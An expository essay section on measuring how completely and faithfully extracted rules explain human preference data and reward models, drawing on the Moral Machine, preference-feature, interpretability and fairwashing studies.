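Few studies of preference data report anything like completeness. Movva and colleagues report something like it for the features that their sparse autoencoder finds in the difference between two responses. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, and then predicted the labels from the features. Only about four features are active for a typical pair. As a stand-in for the best predictor, they fine-tuned a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model.

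They measure success by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. For preference pairs, AUC is the probability that the predictor gives response A a higher chance of being chosen in a random pair where people chose A than in a random pair where they chose B. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Movva and colleagues put this at 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. They also compare the features with the text embeddings, the lists of numbers from which the autoencoder derived them, and find that the features keep 84% of the embeddings' improvement. The averages cover five of the seven datasets:

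| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, embeddings | AUC, reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The 67% is the mean of the last column. Dividing the average gains (0.172 by 0.266) gives 65%. The datasets vary widely, from one that simple features describe almost as well as a reward model does to one where they miss most of the pattern.

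On HH-RLHF, the embeddings reach only 51% of the reward model's gain, so about half the signal is lost before the embeddings are reduced to 32 features. These embeddings represent the responses without the prompt, and some preferences depend on how the two fit together. When Movva and colleagues added terms for this interaction, the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model. They suggest that the remaining gap may partly reflect properties such as whether a response is correct for its prompt. On PRISM, the features do almost as well as the embeddings, so extracting more features from the same embeddings would hardly help.

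The 67% needs two qualifications. The regression uses the numerical strength of each feature, which the verbal descriptions only approximate, so somebody who applied the descriptions by reading the responses would probably capture less. The reward model may also be less accurate than the best possible predictor. Its 3-billion-parameter version was right on 68.6% of Community Alignment pairs and its 8-billion-parameter version on 68.7%, so size doesn't seem to be the limit. But both versions learned from the same labels, and a different approach might find more.

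In Community Alignment, annotators choose among four answers written to reflect different values, and some explain their choices in their own words. Movva and colleagues had a language model check 5,000 of these explanations against the features. At least one of the four most active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. For example, an explanation that praised "practical tips" for booking a flight matched a feature for concrete suggestions. The check ignored direction, so a feature for not discussing a topic would match an explanation that praised discussing it. The check therefore shows that the features often concern what annotators say they noticed, but not that the features explain the annotators' choices.

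A highly complete rule set captures a dataset's harmful preferences along with its harmless ones. The rules for LMArena are 93% complete, the highest figure in the table, and the strongest preference there is against refusals. Responses that avoid sexual content also win less often, by 14 percentage points. Movva and colleagues found the same effect after removing every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so annoyance at being refused doesn't fully explain the unsafe choices. A reward model trained on the original labels was right on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would get 25%.

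### The Moral Machine

The most thorough study of a residual is about moral choices whose inputs are much simpler than text. The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should kill when it can't spare everyone, and it has collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

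Their readable models give each group a value:

v = Σ u_i n_i + Σ λ_m f_m.

n_i is the number of characters of type i in the group, and u_i is that type's weight. There are 20 types, including a girl, a male doctor, a criminal and a dog. f_m is 1 if moral principle m applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and λ_m is the principle's strength. The initial model has two principles, a penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve and a penalty if the group is crossing illegally. The probability of saving the left-hand group is σ(v_left − v_right), the same formula that reward models use to compare two responses.

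The "Utilitarian" version uses only the characters, the "Deontological" version uses only the principles, and the "Hybrid" uses both, for 22 weights in all. Agrawal and colleagues compared them with a neural network that has over 3,000 weights and receives the same information: who is on each side, where the car is heading and what the crossing signal shows. They trained every model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the others. The last column below measures completeness on accuracy, from a coin toss to the network:

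| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.630 | 0.631 | 49% |
| Utilitarian | 0.719 | 0.779 | 82% |
| Hybrid | 0.756 | 0.814 | 96% |
| Hybrid with six new rules | 0.760 | 0.823 | 97% |
| With further comparisons between groups | 0.764 | 0.825 | 99% |
| With two-way combinations | 0.764 | 0.829 | 99% |
| With three-way combinations | 0.768 | 0.830 | 100% |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 | 100% |
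| Table lookup on its own data | 0.804 | 0.890 | – |

Before any refinement, the Hybrid already had a completeness of (0.756 − 0.5) / (0.768 − 0.5) = 96%, using a coin toss as the baseline. Its completeness would be 76% if the baseline were the Utilitarian model.

The table lookup predicts each dilemma's majority from the same decisions it is scored on, so 0.804 is too high an estimate of the best achievable accuracy. For instance, if only one person answered a dilemma, the lookup is always right. The best achievable accuracy is therefore between about 0.768 and 0.804, and the Hybrid's true completeness is between 84% and 96%.

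### Why compare the rules with the network

To find out what the Hybrid was missing, Agrawal and colleagues recommend looking for the dilemmas where its predictions differ most from the network's. They argue that in a large dataset, a list of the dilemmas where its predictions differ most from people's choices fills up with noise.

Write f(x) for people's true tendency on dilemma x, g(x) for the rules' prediction and y for the observed choice, which is f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². The average squared gap between the rules and the data is

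E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

The first term on the right is what the rules really get wrong, and σ² is noise that no rule could remove. Now replace the data with the network's prediction f̂. The gap becomes

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²].

Terms that depend on the network's own errors have replaced the noise. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the network is the better guide once those terms add up to less than σ², which happens with enough data because more data reduces the network's errors but not the noise. Nobody can observe f, so they took the network being more accurate than the rules as a sign that the terms had fallen below σ².

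The condition isn't quite sufficient. A network that made exactly the same mistakes as the rules would easily satisfy it, since the extra terms would be negative, and the comparison would show no residual. The method finds only the rules' errors that the network doesn't share.

The dilemma with the largest gap between the Hybrid and the data shows how the network is useful. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and a dog and three cats are on the other side. Of 649 recorded participants, 99.4% let the car kill the four people, whereas the Hybrid had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 closely similar dilemmas, in which only 11.3% to 25.5% of participants chose to kill the humans.

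Sampling error can't produce this result, which the paper calls noise. If the true figure were 17%, a sample of 649 independent people would rarely miss it by more than 3 points. A recording fault seems more likely, or a few users who submitted the same dilemma many times. Either way, a rule that explained this dilemma would be a mistake. The dilemma stayed at the top of the list through every later version of the model.

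### Reversed verdicts at 96% completeness

The largest gaps between the Hybrid and the network told a different story. In all five, the car is heading for a human who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve to hit an animal that is crossing legally. Most people saved the human, but the Hybrid predicted that most would save the animal. An earlier paper on a smaller part of the data, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), names the characters in such dilemmas. The figures are the percentage who save the human:

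| Human and animal | People | Hybrid rules | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman, cat | 77.9 | 41.1 | 79.7 |
| Baby in a stroller, cat | 82.6 | 42.5 | 80.1 |
| Male doctor, dog | 68.8 | 30.7 | 70.7 |
| Man, cat | 69.2 | 30.8 | 73.4 |
| Old woman, cat | 67.0 | 30.6 | 62.2 |

On that smaller dataset, too, the rules were 96% complete, with an accuracy of 0.763 against the network's 0.774.

The cause is easy to trace in a model with 22 weights. The penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving were each reasonable on average, but together they outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Most people evidently don't add up the penalties this way, and put human life ahead of both.

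Errors of this kind barely affect overall accuracy because the dilemmas are rare. In the larger dataset, the five dilemmas with the biggest gaps account for 7,942 decisions, about 0.05% of the total. Correcting the errors in all five would raise accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points. Completeness weights every decision equally, so it does not measure how serious a given error would be.

### The rules that closed the gap

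Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals. The next cluster of gaps concerned age, so they added a rule that favours the young over the old. These are two of the six contrasts that the website's designers built into the dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues also added the other four: more lives against fewer, women against men, fit people against fat people, and high status against low status.

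Later rounds produced finer rules. The second round added comparisons of groups such as pregnant women or doctors with other humans, and split age into several contrasts. The third and fourth allowed each contrast to vary with the crossing signal, the car's direction or both. The final model has 211 weights, still far fewer than the network, and matches the network's accuracy.

Reading such a model one weight at a time can mislead. The preference for humans is now in a separate rule for humans against animals, which has a weight of 1.034, so the individual weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) suggest almost no preference between them.

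An automatic search did worse than the six rules. Agrawal and colleagues started a statistical procedure with every usable two-way and three-way combination of the Hybrid's features, 1,562 features in the first round, and repeatedly dropped those with no clear effect. The final accuracy was 0.758, below the 0.760 that the six rules achieved in a single round. A contrast such as humans against animals depends on all the characters present, so no combination of two or three of them can express it.

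Anyone who searches through residuals for patterns will find some that are accidental. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested three of their findings in preregistered experiments, for which they recruited 2,086 new participants:

- Criminals lose part of the protection that other humans get against animals. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved a criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.
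- People excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. Adding an adult to both sides should then matter only when the children's side is crossing illegally. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight predicted non-differences held.
- People give less valued individuals no benefit of the doubt. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a man instead of a woman, participants saved him 14% of the time. Halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing would have been 25%. When the car was heading for the woman, the rate was close to halfway. All eight predictions held.

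The result about children is less certain than it appears from the count. In the paper's detailed table, participants saved children who were crossing illegally more often when an adult was present (71% versus 64% in one condition). This is the opposite of both the explanation in the text and the pattern in the original data. Either the table's column headings are swapped or the effect changed direction.

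### Sorting a residual

A residual can come from four sources: noise, missing rules, rules combined in the wrong way and differences between groups of people. They call for different remedies, and a sequence of increasingly well-informed predictors can give a rough idea of the size of each. The figures here are invented:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Likely source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The rules with their usual executor | 66% | – |
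| A flexible model given only the rules' votes | 69% | 3 points from wrong composition |
| A reward model given the full text | 75% | 6 points from missing rules |
| A reward model also given the annotator's identity | 79% | 4 points from differences between people |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 21 points of noise, or signal no model has found |

**Noise.** Asking annotators the same questions twice puts limits on the last row. If they give the same answer on 75% of pairs, the maximum accuracy for predictors that know who is choosing is between 75% and 85%. One predictor has already reached 79%, so noise accounts for 15 to 21 points and a better model might still gain up to 6. Faulty records need a different check, such as the comparison with 44 similar dilemmas, because asking again would not reveal why the original answers were wrong.

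A theory can leave a residual because it combines the right features in the wrong way. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) tested for this using the invented coin flips. They gave standard learning algorithms the features that researchers already considered important and let them find the best way to combine those features. The resulting predictions were nearly as good as table lookup's, whereas the published theories captured only about 15% of the possible improvement. So researchers had roughly the right features but the wrong formula. Fudenberg and colleagues later found that a table based only on the number of heads so far was 59% complete.

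The same test can be applied to a constitution. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments with refined principles, an ensemble of decision trees was no more accurate than a simple majority vote, even though the trees can learn complicated combinations of votes. This suggests that how the votes were combined wasn't the main problem, although the trees had little data to learn from.

Agrawal and colleagues' procedure is the natural test for missing rules. Researchers find the cases where the rules and the black-box model differ most, look for what those cases have in common, add a rule for it, and check the new rule on held-out cases and then on new participants. A second extraction method can also expose omissions. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues put ten of their own features and ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI in the same regression. In total, 34 of the 50 features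 and 21 of the 50 principles still helped to predict the labels, so each list contained rules that the other lacked.

Sometimes an extracted rule is wrong only because it lacks a condition. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, even though about three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that people may just dislike irrelevant answers. In one, someone asks how to build a website, and the losing response starts with the environmental impact of web hosting. A rule against mentioning sustainability would fit these pairs well but fail on prompts about the environment. If the dataset has few such prompts, the mistake won't show up in the residual.

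Whether a gap is classed as a missing rule or as wrong composition depends on what counts as an ingredient. The Moral Machine network had the same inputs as the Hybrid, so by Kleinberg and colleagues' test its entire lead came from better composition. Yet "save humans before animals" is clearly a rule missing from the original list. For a specification, being able to state the correction in words matters more than which label it gets.

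Movva and colleagues test for differences between groups by fitting the regression twice, once with a single weight for a feature and once with a separate weight for each group, and checking whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. The weight on sustainability varied with country and political views. Individual annotators disagreed most about whether prose was better than bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. Learning each annotator's own weight for this feature, from up to 16 of their conversations, raised AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1%.

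Information about people improves both the best achievable predictions and the rules' predictions, so completeness may hardly change. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five gambles, the best achievable error on other gambles was 55.45, compared with 65.58 in the analysis without groups. The completeness of prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, rose only from 95% to 96%. Reports of completeness should therefore state whether the predictors had any information about who was choosing.

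Group differences can reverse a verdict even when the underlying rule holds in both groups. In the original Moral Machine data, when the car was heading for a criminal who was crossing illegally and the alternative was a dog, 37% of people saved the criminal, compared with 63% in the follow-up experiment. Both groups saved criminals less often than other humans, but a rule set fitted to the website's visitors would save the dog, unlike most people in the experiment.

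## How complex a rule set may be

Adding rules can reduce the residual to almost zero, but it makes the rule set harder to read. In the Moral Machine study, matching the network took 211 weights instead of 22. Since people extract rules to read them, reports of fidelity or completeness should include a measure of the rule set's size.

### Ways to measure size

For a list of if-then rules, researchers usually count the rules and the conditions in each rule. For a tree, they count the leaves, one per rule, and measure the depth, the largest number of tests on any path to a leaf. For weighted features, they count the nonzero weights or the features active in a typical case. Movva and colleagues have 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical case. Total size matters most to an auditor who wants to read everything, while depth and the number of active features matter more to someone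 checking a single verdict.

Sabbatini and Calegari show that these counts depend on notation. If the output is the same for blue and red objects, the rule set could equivalently contain two rules with one condition each, one rule with two conditions joined by "or", or one rule with one condition, that the colour is in {blue, red}. Compact notations can also be hard to read. "At least 4 of these 9 conditions hold" is a single test of the kind TREPAN uses, but writing it as plain rules takes 126 rules of four conditions each. In an ordered list, the fourth rule applies only when the first three don't, so the reader has to remember their conditions too.

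Description length puts different notations on one scale by counting the bits it takes to write the rules in a fixed code. Suppose every split in a tree tests one of 32 yes-or-no features. One bit per node records whether it is a split or a leaf, five bits pick the feature at each split, and one bit gives the verdict at each leaf. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits, so

bits = (2L − 1) + 5(L − 1) + L = 8L − 6.

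A tree with 17 leaves takes 130 bits to encode. This length depends on the encoding, especially on which features it treats as given. A feature such as "gives direct advice" takes five bits here, however much judgement is needed to recognise direct advice.

### Trading fidelity against size

A developer can limit size with a cap or with a penalty. Bewley and colleagues use both when they learn reward trees from preference labels. They stop growing a tree when it reaches a maximum number of leaves, then prune it to the version that minimises

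loss + α × L,

where the loss measures how many preferences the tree gets wrong and α is the price of a leaf.

The effect of α is easiest to see on a fidelity-complexity curve, which gives the best fidelity found at each size. The fidelities below are invented, and the bits are calculated from the formula above. The last two columns add the bits needed to list the pairs on which the tree is wrong, about N × H(q) for N pairs and a disagreement rate q, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

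| Leaves | Fidelity | Points gained per extra leaf | Bits for the tree | Bits for tree and errors, 400 pairs | Bits for tree and errors, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 2 | 402 | 4,002 |
| 2 | 70% | 20 | 10 | 363 | 3,535 |
| 3 | 78% | 8 | 18 | 322 | 3,059 |
| 5 | 84% | 3 | 34 | 288 | 2,571 |
| 9 | 87% | 0.75 | 66 | 289 | 2,296 |
| 17 | 88% | 0.125 | 130 | 342 | 2,247 |
| 33 | 88.5% | 0.03 | 258 | 464 | 2,317 |

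A cap of ten leaves selects the tree with nine. A penalty of 1 percentage point per leaf selects the tree with five, because the next four leaves gain only 0.75 points each. A penalty of 0.1 points selects the tree with 17. The right penalty depends on how much the developer values readability, so it can't be determined from the curve alone.

Minimising total description length sets the penalty for complexity automatically. With 400 pairs, the total is shortest at five leaves and only slightly longer at nine. With 4,000 pairs, it is shortest at 17, because each point of fidelity saves ten times as many error bits while a leaf takes the same number of bits to describe. This is a sensible way to decide how large a rule set the data can support, but it doesn't account for whether anyone can read the result.

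A larger rule set can do worse on held-out cases. Clifford and colleagues measured the accuracy of a majority vote among a constitution's principles as they added more. Accuracy improved only marginally after 20 to 30 principles, and on Chatbot Arena it fell beyond that point because weaker principles began to outvote better ones. They therefore used 30 principles.

Bewley and colleagues built trees with about 20 leaves and examined one in detail, a 17-leaf tree that scores how well one simulated aircraft chases another. One of its leaves is based on a single moment from one flight and gives a high reward to a position far from the other aircraft, which seems unjustified. That leaf adds as much to the leaf count as the one that correctly penalises flying too low. In a tree of this size, a reader can find the bad leaf and trace it to its source.

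### A vote that no small tree can copy

The size of a rule set also depends on its form. Suppose a constitution has d principles, each of which votes for A or B, and the majority decides the verdict. Written as weighted features, this rule needs d equal weights. Clifford and colleagues prove that, for odd d, a decision tree that always gives the same verdict as the majority vote needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves, which is 128 for 15 principles.

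The proof works by counting. With 15 votes, A needs eight to win. If a path ended in the verdict A after finding only seven votes for A, the remaining votes could all be for B and the verdict would be wrong. Every leaf with the verdict A must therefore fix at least eight votes. At most seven votes remain free, so the leaf covers at most 2⁷ = 128 of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible vote patterns. A wins in half of all patterns, or 16,384, so at least 16,384 / 128 = 128 leaves must have the verdict A.

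The true number is much higher than this minimum. A path can end only when one side has eight votes, and there are 12,870 ways to get there, each of which is a leaf. A tree for 29 principles has about 155 million leaves. A person could easily follow the tree for 15 principles in one case, since it is only 15 tests deep, but it has too many leaves to read in full.

A priority vote, by contrast, makes a small tree. The tree tests the top principle first, ends if that principle favours A or B, and moves to the next if it doesn't apply. With d principles, the tree has two leaves per principle and one for cases where none applies, or 2d + 1 in total. For 15 principles, that is 31 leaves.

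Weighted features have the opposite weakness. They can reproduce both kinds of vote, since giving the principles weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on makes each one outweigh all the lower-weighted ones combined. But no weights on separate features can express "prefer the shorter answer if the user is in a hurry, and the longer one otherwise", because the user's hurry is the same for both responses and cancels out of the score difference. A tree needs four leaves for this rule, although the usual algorithms may not find it. If half the users are in a hurry, testing only for hurry or only for which response is shorter doesn't improve the predictions, and Bewley and colleagues' trees stop growing when no single split helps.

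When a small tree fits a reward model badly, the model's preferences may be complicated, or they may be simple but require a large tree to express. Fitting a weighted sum or a majority vote to the same features helps distinguish these cases. Thrun's robot arm may be an example of the second, because rules that set a separate limit for each joint can only approximate a slanted boundary in many small steps.

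Two results support this reading. With Clifford and colleagues' refined principles, the decision trees matched the priority vote on 95.5% of test pairs but the majority vote on 83.7%. The trees had apparently learned something close to a priority order, though the majority vote was slightly more accurate. Bewley and colleagues trained agents on three aircraft tasks using either trees or neural networks as the reward. The trees fell furthest behind on the task whose true reward was a simple weighted sum. The typical shortfall with trees was 12% on this task and 4% to 5% on the other two, on a scale where 0% is the performance of an agent given the true reward and 100% is that of a random agent. Bewley and colleagues suspect that trees catch up as the true reward becomes less linear, but say this needs further experiments.

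### Theories that could have fitted anything

A formula with few parameters can still be very flexible. Prospect theory, for example, needs only three parameters to reach its 95% completeness on gambles. That would mean little if the theory could have fitted almost any set of valuations. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, tested this by fitting the theory to imaginary people. They generated 100 random sets of valuations for 25 gambles, requiring only that each value lie between the gamble's two prizes and that a better gamble never be worth less. For each random set f, they calculated

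δ_f = (distance from f to the theory's best fit) / (distance from f to a naive rule's predictions).

Restrictiveness is the average of δ_f. It is 0 for a theory that can fit every random set and 1 for a theory that never improves on the naive rule. On real data, 1 − δ is the theory's completeness, so 1 minus restrictiveness is its average completeness on random data:

| Free parameters | Completeness, real data | Completeness, random data | Restrictiveness |
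|---|---|---|---|
| Value of money (1), distortion of probabilities (2) | 95% | 71% | 0.29 |
| Distortion of probabilities (2) | 91% | 51% | 0.49 |
| Value of money (1), distortion of probabilities (1) | 84% | 57% | 0.43 |
| Value of money (1), which is expected utility | 18% | 19% | 0.81 |

Prospect theory would have achieved most of its 95% completeness however people had behaved. Counting parameters is misleading, because one of the two versions with two parameters is both more complete and more restrictive than the other. Expected utility fits real people's behavior no better than it fits random behavior.

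Held-out tests catch rules that fit the noise in a small sample, but they don't detect this kind of flexibility. With enough data, a flexible theory passes them whatever pattern people follow. Restrictiveness has a weakness too, because it depends on what somebody decides to count as conceivable behaviour. When Fudenberg and colleagues varied the random distribution slightly, the restrictiveness of the three-parameter version ranged from 0.17 to 0.41.

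Ordinary completeness also scores the best-fitting version of a theory, which nobody can identify before seeing some of the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead fixes a probability distribution over the parameters in advance and draws rules from it at random:

probabilistic completeness = (E_naive − average error of the drawn rules) / (E_naive − E_best).

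Einsiedler based the distributions on earlier studies and tested rules drawn from them on valuations from 179 people. The rules kept 66% of fitted prospect theory's completeness and 85% of expected utility's. They kept only 3% for disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that would disappoint them. Almost all of that theory's completeness came from fitting its parameters to the new data rather than from what earlier research had established about them.

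The same check would work for a rule extraction method. A researcher could invent annotators with arbitrary tastes, extract rules from their choices, and compare the completeness of those rules with that of rules extracted from real labels. If the two are similar, the method is a good general-purpose tool, but its success with real people is no evidence that their preferences have the structure it assumes. An ordinary held-out test of the finished rules is still fair, because a tree with fixed splits and verdicts has nothing left to fit.

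### What people can follow

Lage, Chen and colleagues measured how the size and layout of rules affect the people using them in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation, or decided whether changing one fact would change the answer.

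Each extra line of rules, from 2 to 10 lines, added about 1 second to the response time. Each extra item in a rule's output added about 2 seconds, and each newly defined concept about 6. Repeating conditions across the rules did not significantly change it. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. Questions about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predictions in the experiment on length, and people got more of them wrong. This is worrying for a specification, because its readers will often want to know what would have changed a verdict.

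An earlier experiment, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found that longer explanations and new concepts slowed people down but had little effect on accuracy. In that experiment, extra lines had the largest effect on response time.

Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when each line spelled out a concept than when the concept was defined once and then referred to by name, even though using the name made the lines shorter and simpler. They suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. A constitution that defines "harmful" in one place and uses the word in ten others may slow readers in a similar way, but the single definition prevents anyone from changing the meaning in one principle and forgetting to change it in the rest.

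No single measure of size predicts ease of use for every dataset. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) timed machine learning researchers as they predicted the outputs of decision trees. They used the times to search, among trees that met a minimum accuracy, for the one people could follow fastest. For trees that sort edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, the search settled on a tree with few nodes and short paths. For trees that predict income from census data, it settled on one with few features. In simulations, the best tree by one measure of size could rank low by another.

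Sometimes people want more detail. Lage, Ross and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Of the studies Lage, Chen and colleagues review, one found that more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people understand how it worked. Another found that overly detailed explanations from a medical system led people to rely on it too much, and a third found that longer explanations of house price predictions made the predictions harder to reproduce.

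These results don't support a universal limit on the number of rules, but they suggest testing a rule set by giving it to the people who will use it and measuring how often they correctly predict the reward model's verdicts on new pairs. Suppose a small rule set has 85% fidelity and readers apply it correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, readers predict the model correctly on 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5% of pairs. If a larger set has 88% fidelity but readers apply it correctly only 85% of the time, they predict the model correctly on 76.6% of pairs, which is worse than with the small set despite the higher fidelity.

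### Vague words

All the aliens' rules had clear conditions, such as whether it was raining. Principles in plain language often don't, and a short one can hide a lot of complexity in a single word. The extreme case is a constitution that consists only of "Select the better response". GPT-4o did well on AlpacaEval with little more instruction than that, so this constitution would appear very short and quite accurate, although all the complexity would be in GPT-4o.

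Sabbatini and Calegari describe a milder version in rules that replace a range of numbers with a label. "X is medium" is shorter than "X is between 0.3 and 0.6", but readers need to know how "medium" is defined and, in some systems, how strongly a given value counts as medium. A system that uses such labels at least records their definitions. Clifford and colleagues' original procedure produced a principle that has no such definition, which favours a response with "a conclusive and meaningful resolution". They found that such broad principles tended to leave the real decision to the executor.

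Making a principle more precise usually makes it longer, for example by adding an exception. Refining the principles lowered agreement between different models on whether a principle applied, from 82.8% to 80.9%, largely because of the weakest model. Clifford and colleagues think the refined principles are less ambiguous but more complex, which would make them harder for a weak model to apply.

A vague constitution resembles a theory with free parameters, because it permits many readings and each model that applies it uses one of them. Reporting only the highest-scoring model's result is like reporting only the best fit. Suppose a constitution scores 66% with one language model but averages 58% across five that are equally good at following clear rules. The average is the better estimate of what its words convey to a new reader. Adding definitions until the five models mostly agree would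 show how long the constitution is once its meaning is spelled out.

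## Rules that match the decisions but not the reasons

A rule set can be short, clear and highly faithful to a model on held-out cases, yet still give the wrong reasons for the model's decisions. This happens when the feature a rule names usually occurs together with the one the model responds to. The rule then reliably predicts the model's decisions only as long as the two features keep occurring together.

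### Length or care

Suppose a reward model gives the higher score to the more careful of two answers, meaning the one that includes checks of its claims and states what is uncertain. In 950 of 1,000 test pairs, the more careful answer is also the longer one. The rule "prefer the longer answer" matches the model on those 950 pairs, so its fidelity is 95%. Four of the six sets of trees in Craven's experiments had lower fidelity.

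The correct rule can even get a lower score, because judging which answer is more careful introduces errors that counting words does not. If the executor misjudges this in 6% of pairs, the rule "prefer the more careful answer" has a fidelity of 94%. A method that selects whichever of the two rules has higher fidelity will then choose the wrong one.

Weighted features have the same problem. When the longer answer is also the more careful one, only the sum of the two weights affects the score difference, so very different weights give identical predictions:

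| Weight on length | Weight on care | Careful answer's chance of winning when it is longer (950 pairs) | Careful answer's chance of winning when it is shorter (50 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |

Only the 50 conflicting pairs can distinguish these models. On those pairs, the length rule has a fidelity of 0% and the care rule about 94%, so fidelity on them is worth reporting separately. A random sample of 20 pairs has a 36% chance of containing no conflicting pairs.

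### An explanation without race or gender

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested whether rules of this kind mislead people. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict the risk of releasing that person on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted.

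The model was itself a set of rules, so people could read it directly. Lakkaraju and Bastani also produced three explanations of it, using a modified version of MUSE that could include or exclude chosen features. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
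|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity hardly varied, and trust depended almost entirely on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, despite a warning that the explanations were only correlational. Each group had about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise (9.1% is presumably one person in eleven), but the gap between 10% and 70% or more is too large to attribute to chance.

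An explanation can leave out race and stay faithful because other facts about a defendant, such as a postcode, partly reveal it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that there is always an innocent-looking explanation whose disagreement with the model is at most

d + 2r + a.

Here d is the disagreement of the best unrestricted explanation. The restriction error r is the disagreement between the model and the best substitute model that avoids the forbidden features. The term a is the extra disagreement from explaining that substitute with only acceptable rules. If d is 1%, r is 2% and a is 0.5%, the total is 5.5%, so some explanation without race or gender has a fidelity of at least 94.5%. If another feature reveals the forbidden one perfectly, as in the x₁ and x₂ example, fidelity can reach 100%.

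The six remaining students could explore the model through MUSE, which lets users ask, for example, how a model treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they choose the questions.

### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for flattering explanations. They define fairwashing as promoting a false impression that a model respects some ethical value. In their scenario, a group of people complain about a company's decisions, and the company looks for a rule list that reproduces those decisions but appears fairer. Their algorithm, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low value of

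(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and β sets how much weight the search gives it. The algorithm produces 50 lists for each setting, and the company can publish whichever one it prefers.

Aïvodji and colleagues chose the most faithful rule list among those that were at most half as unfair as the model. For a model that predicts high incomes, the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. The chosen list had a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature for the model but the least important for the list. For a model that predicts reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 17 points in the model and 8 in the chosen list, which had a fidelity of 74.8%.

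Fidelity is a weak safeguard here because an explanation can look fairer by changing only a few verdicts. If a third of the people are women, giving 7.2% of the women a more favourable verdict closes a gap of 7.2 points but changes only 2.4% of all verdicts.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that testing an explanation on people the company didn't have in mind seldom works as a defence. They used four datasets, four kinds of model and four definitions of unfairness. Explanations at most half as unfair as the model had fidelities above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. Fidelity and unfairness were similar for people outside the complaining group. Explanations often transferred to other models too. One with a fidelity of 95% to a neural network matched three other models on 93% to 95%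 of cases.

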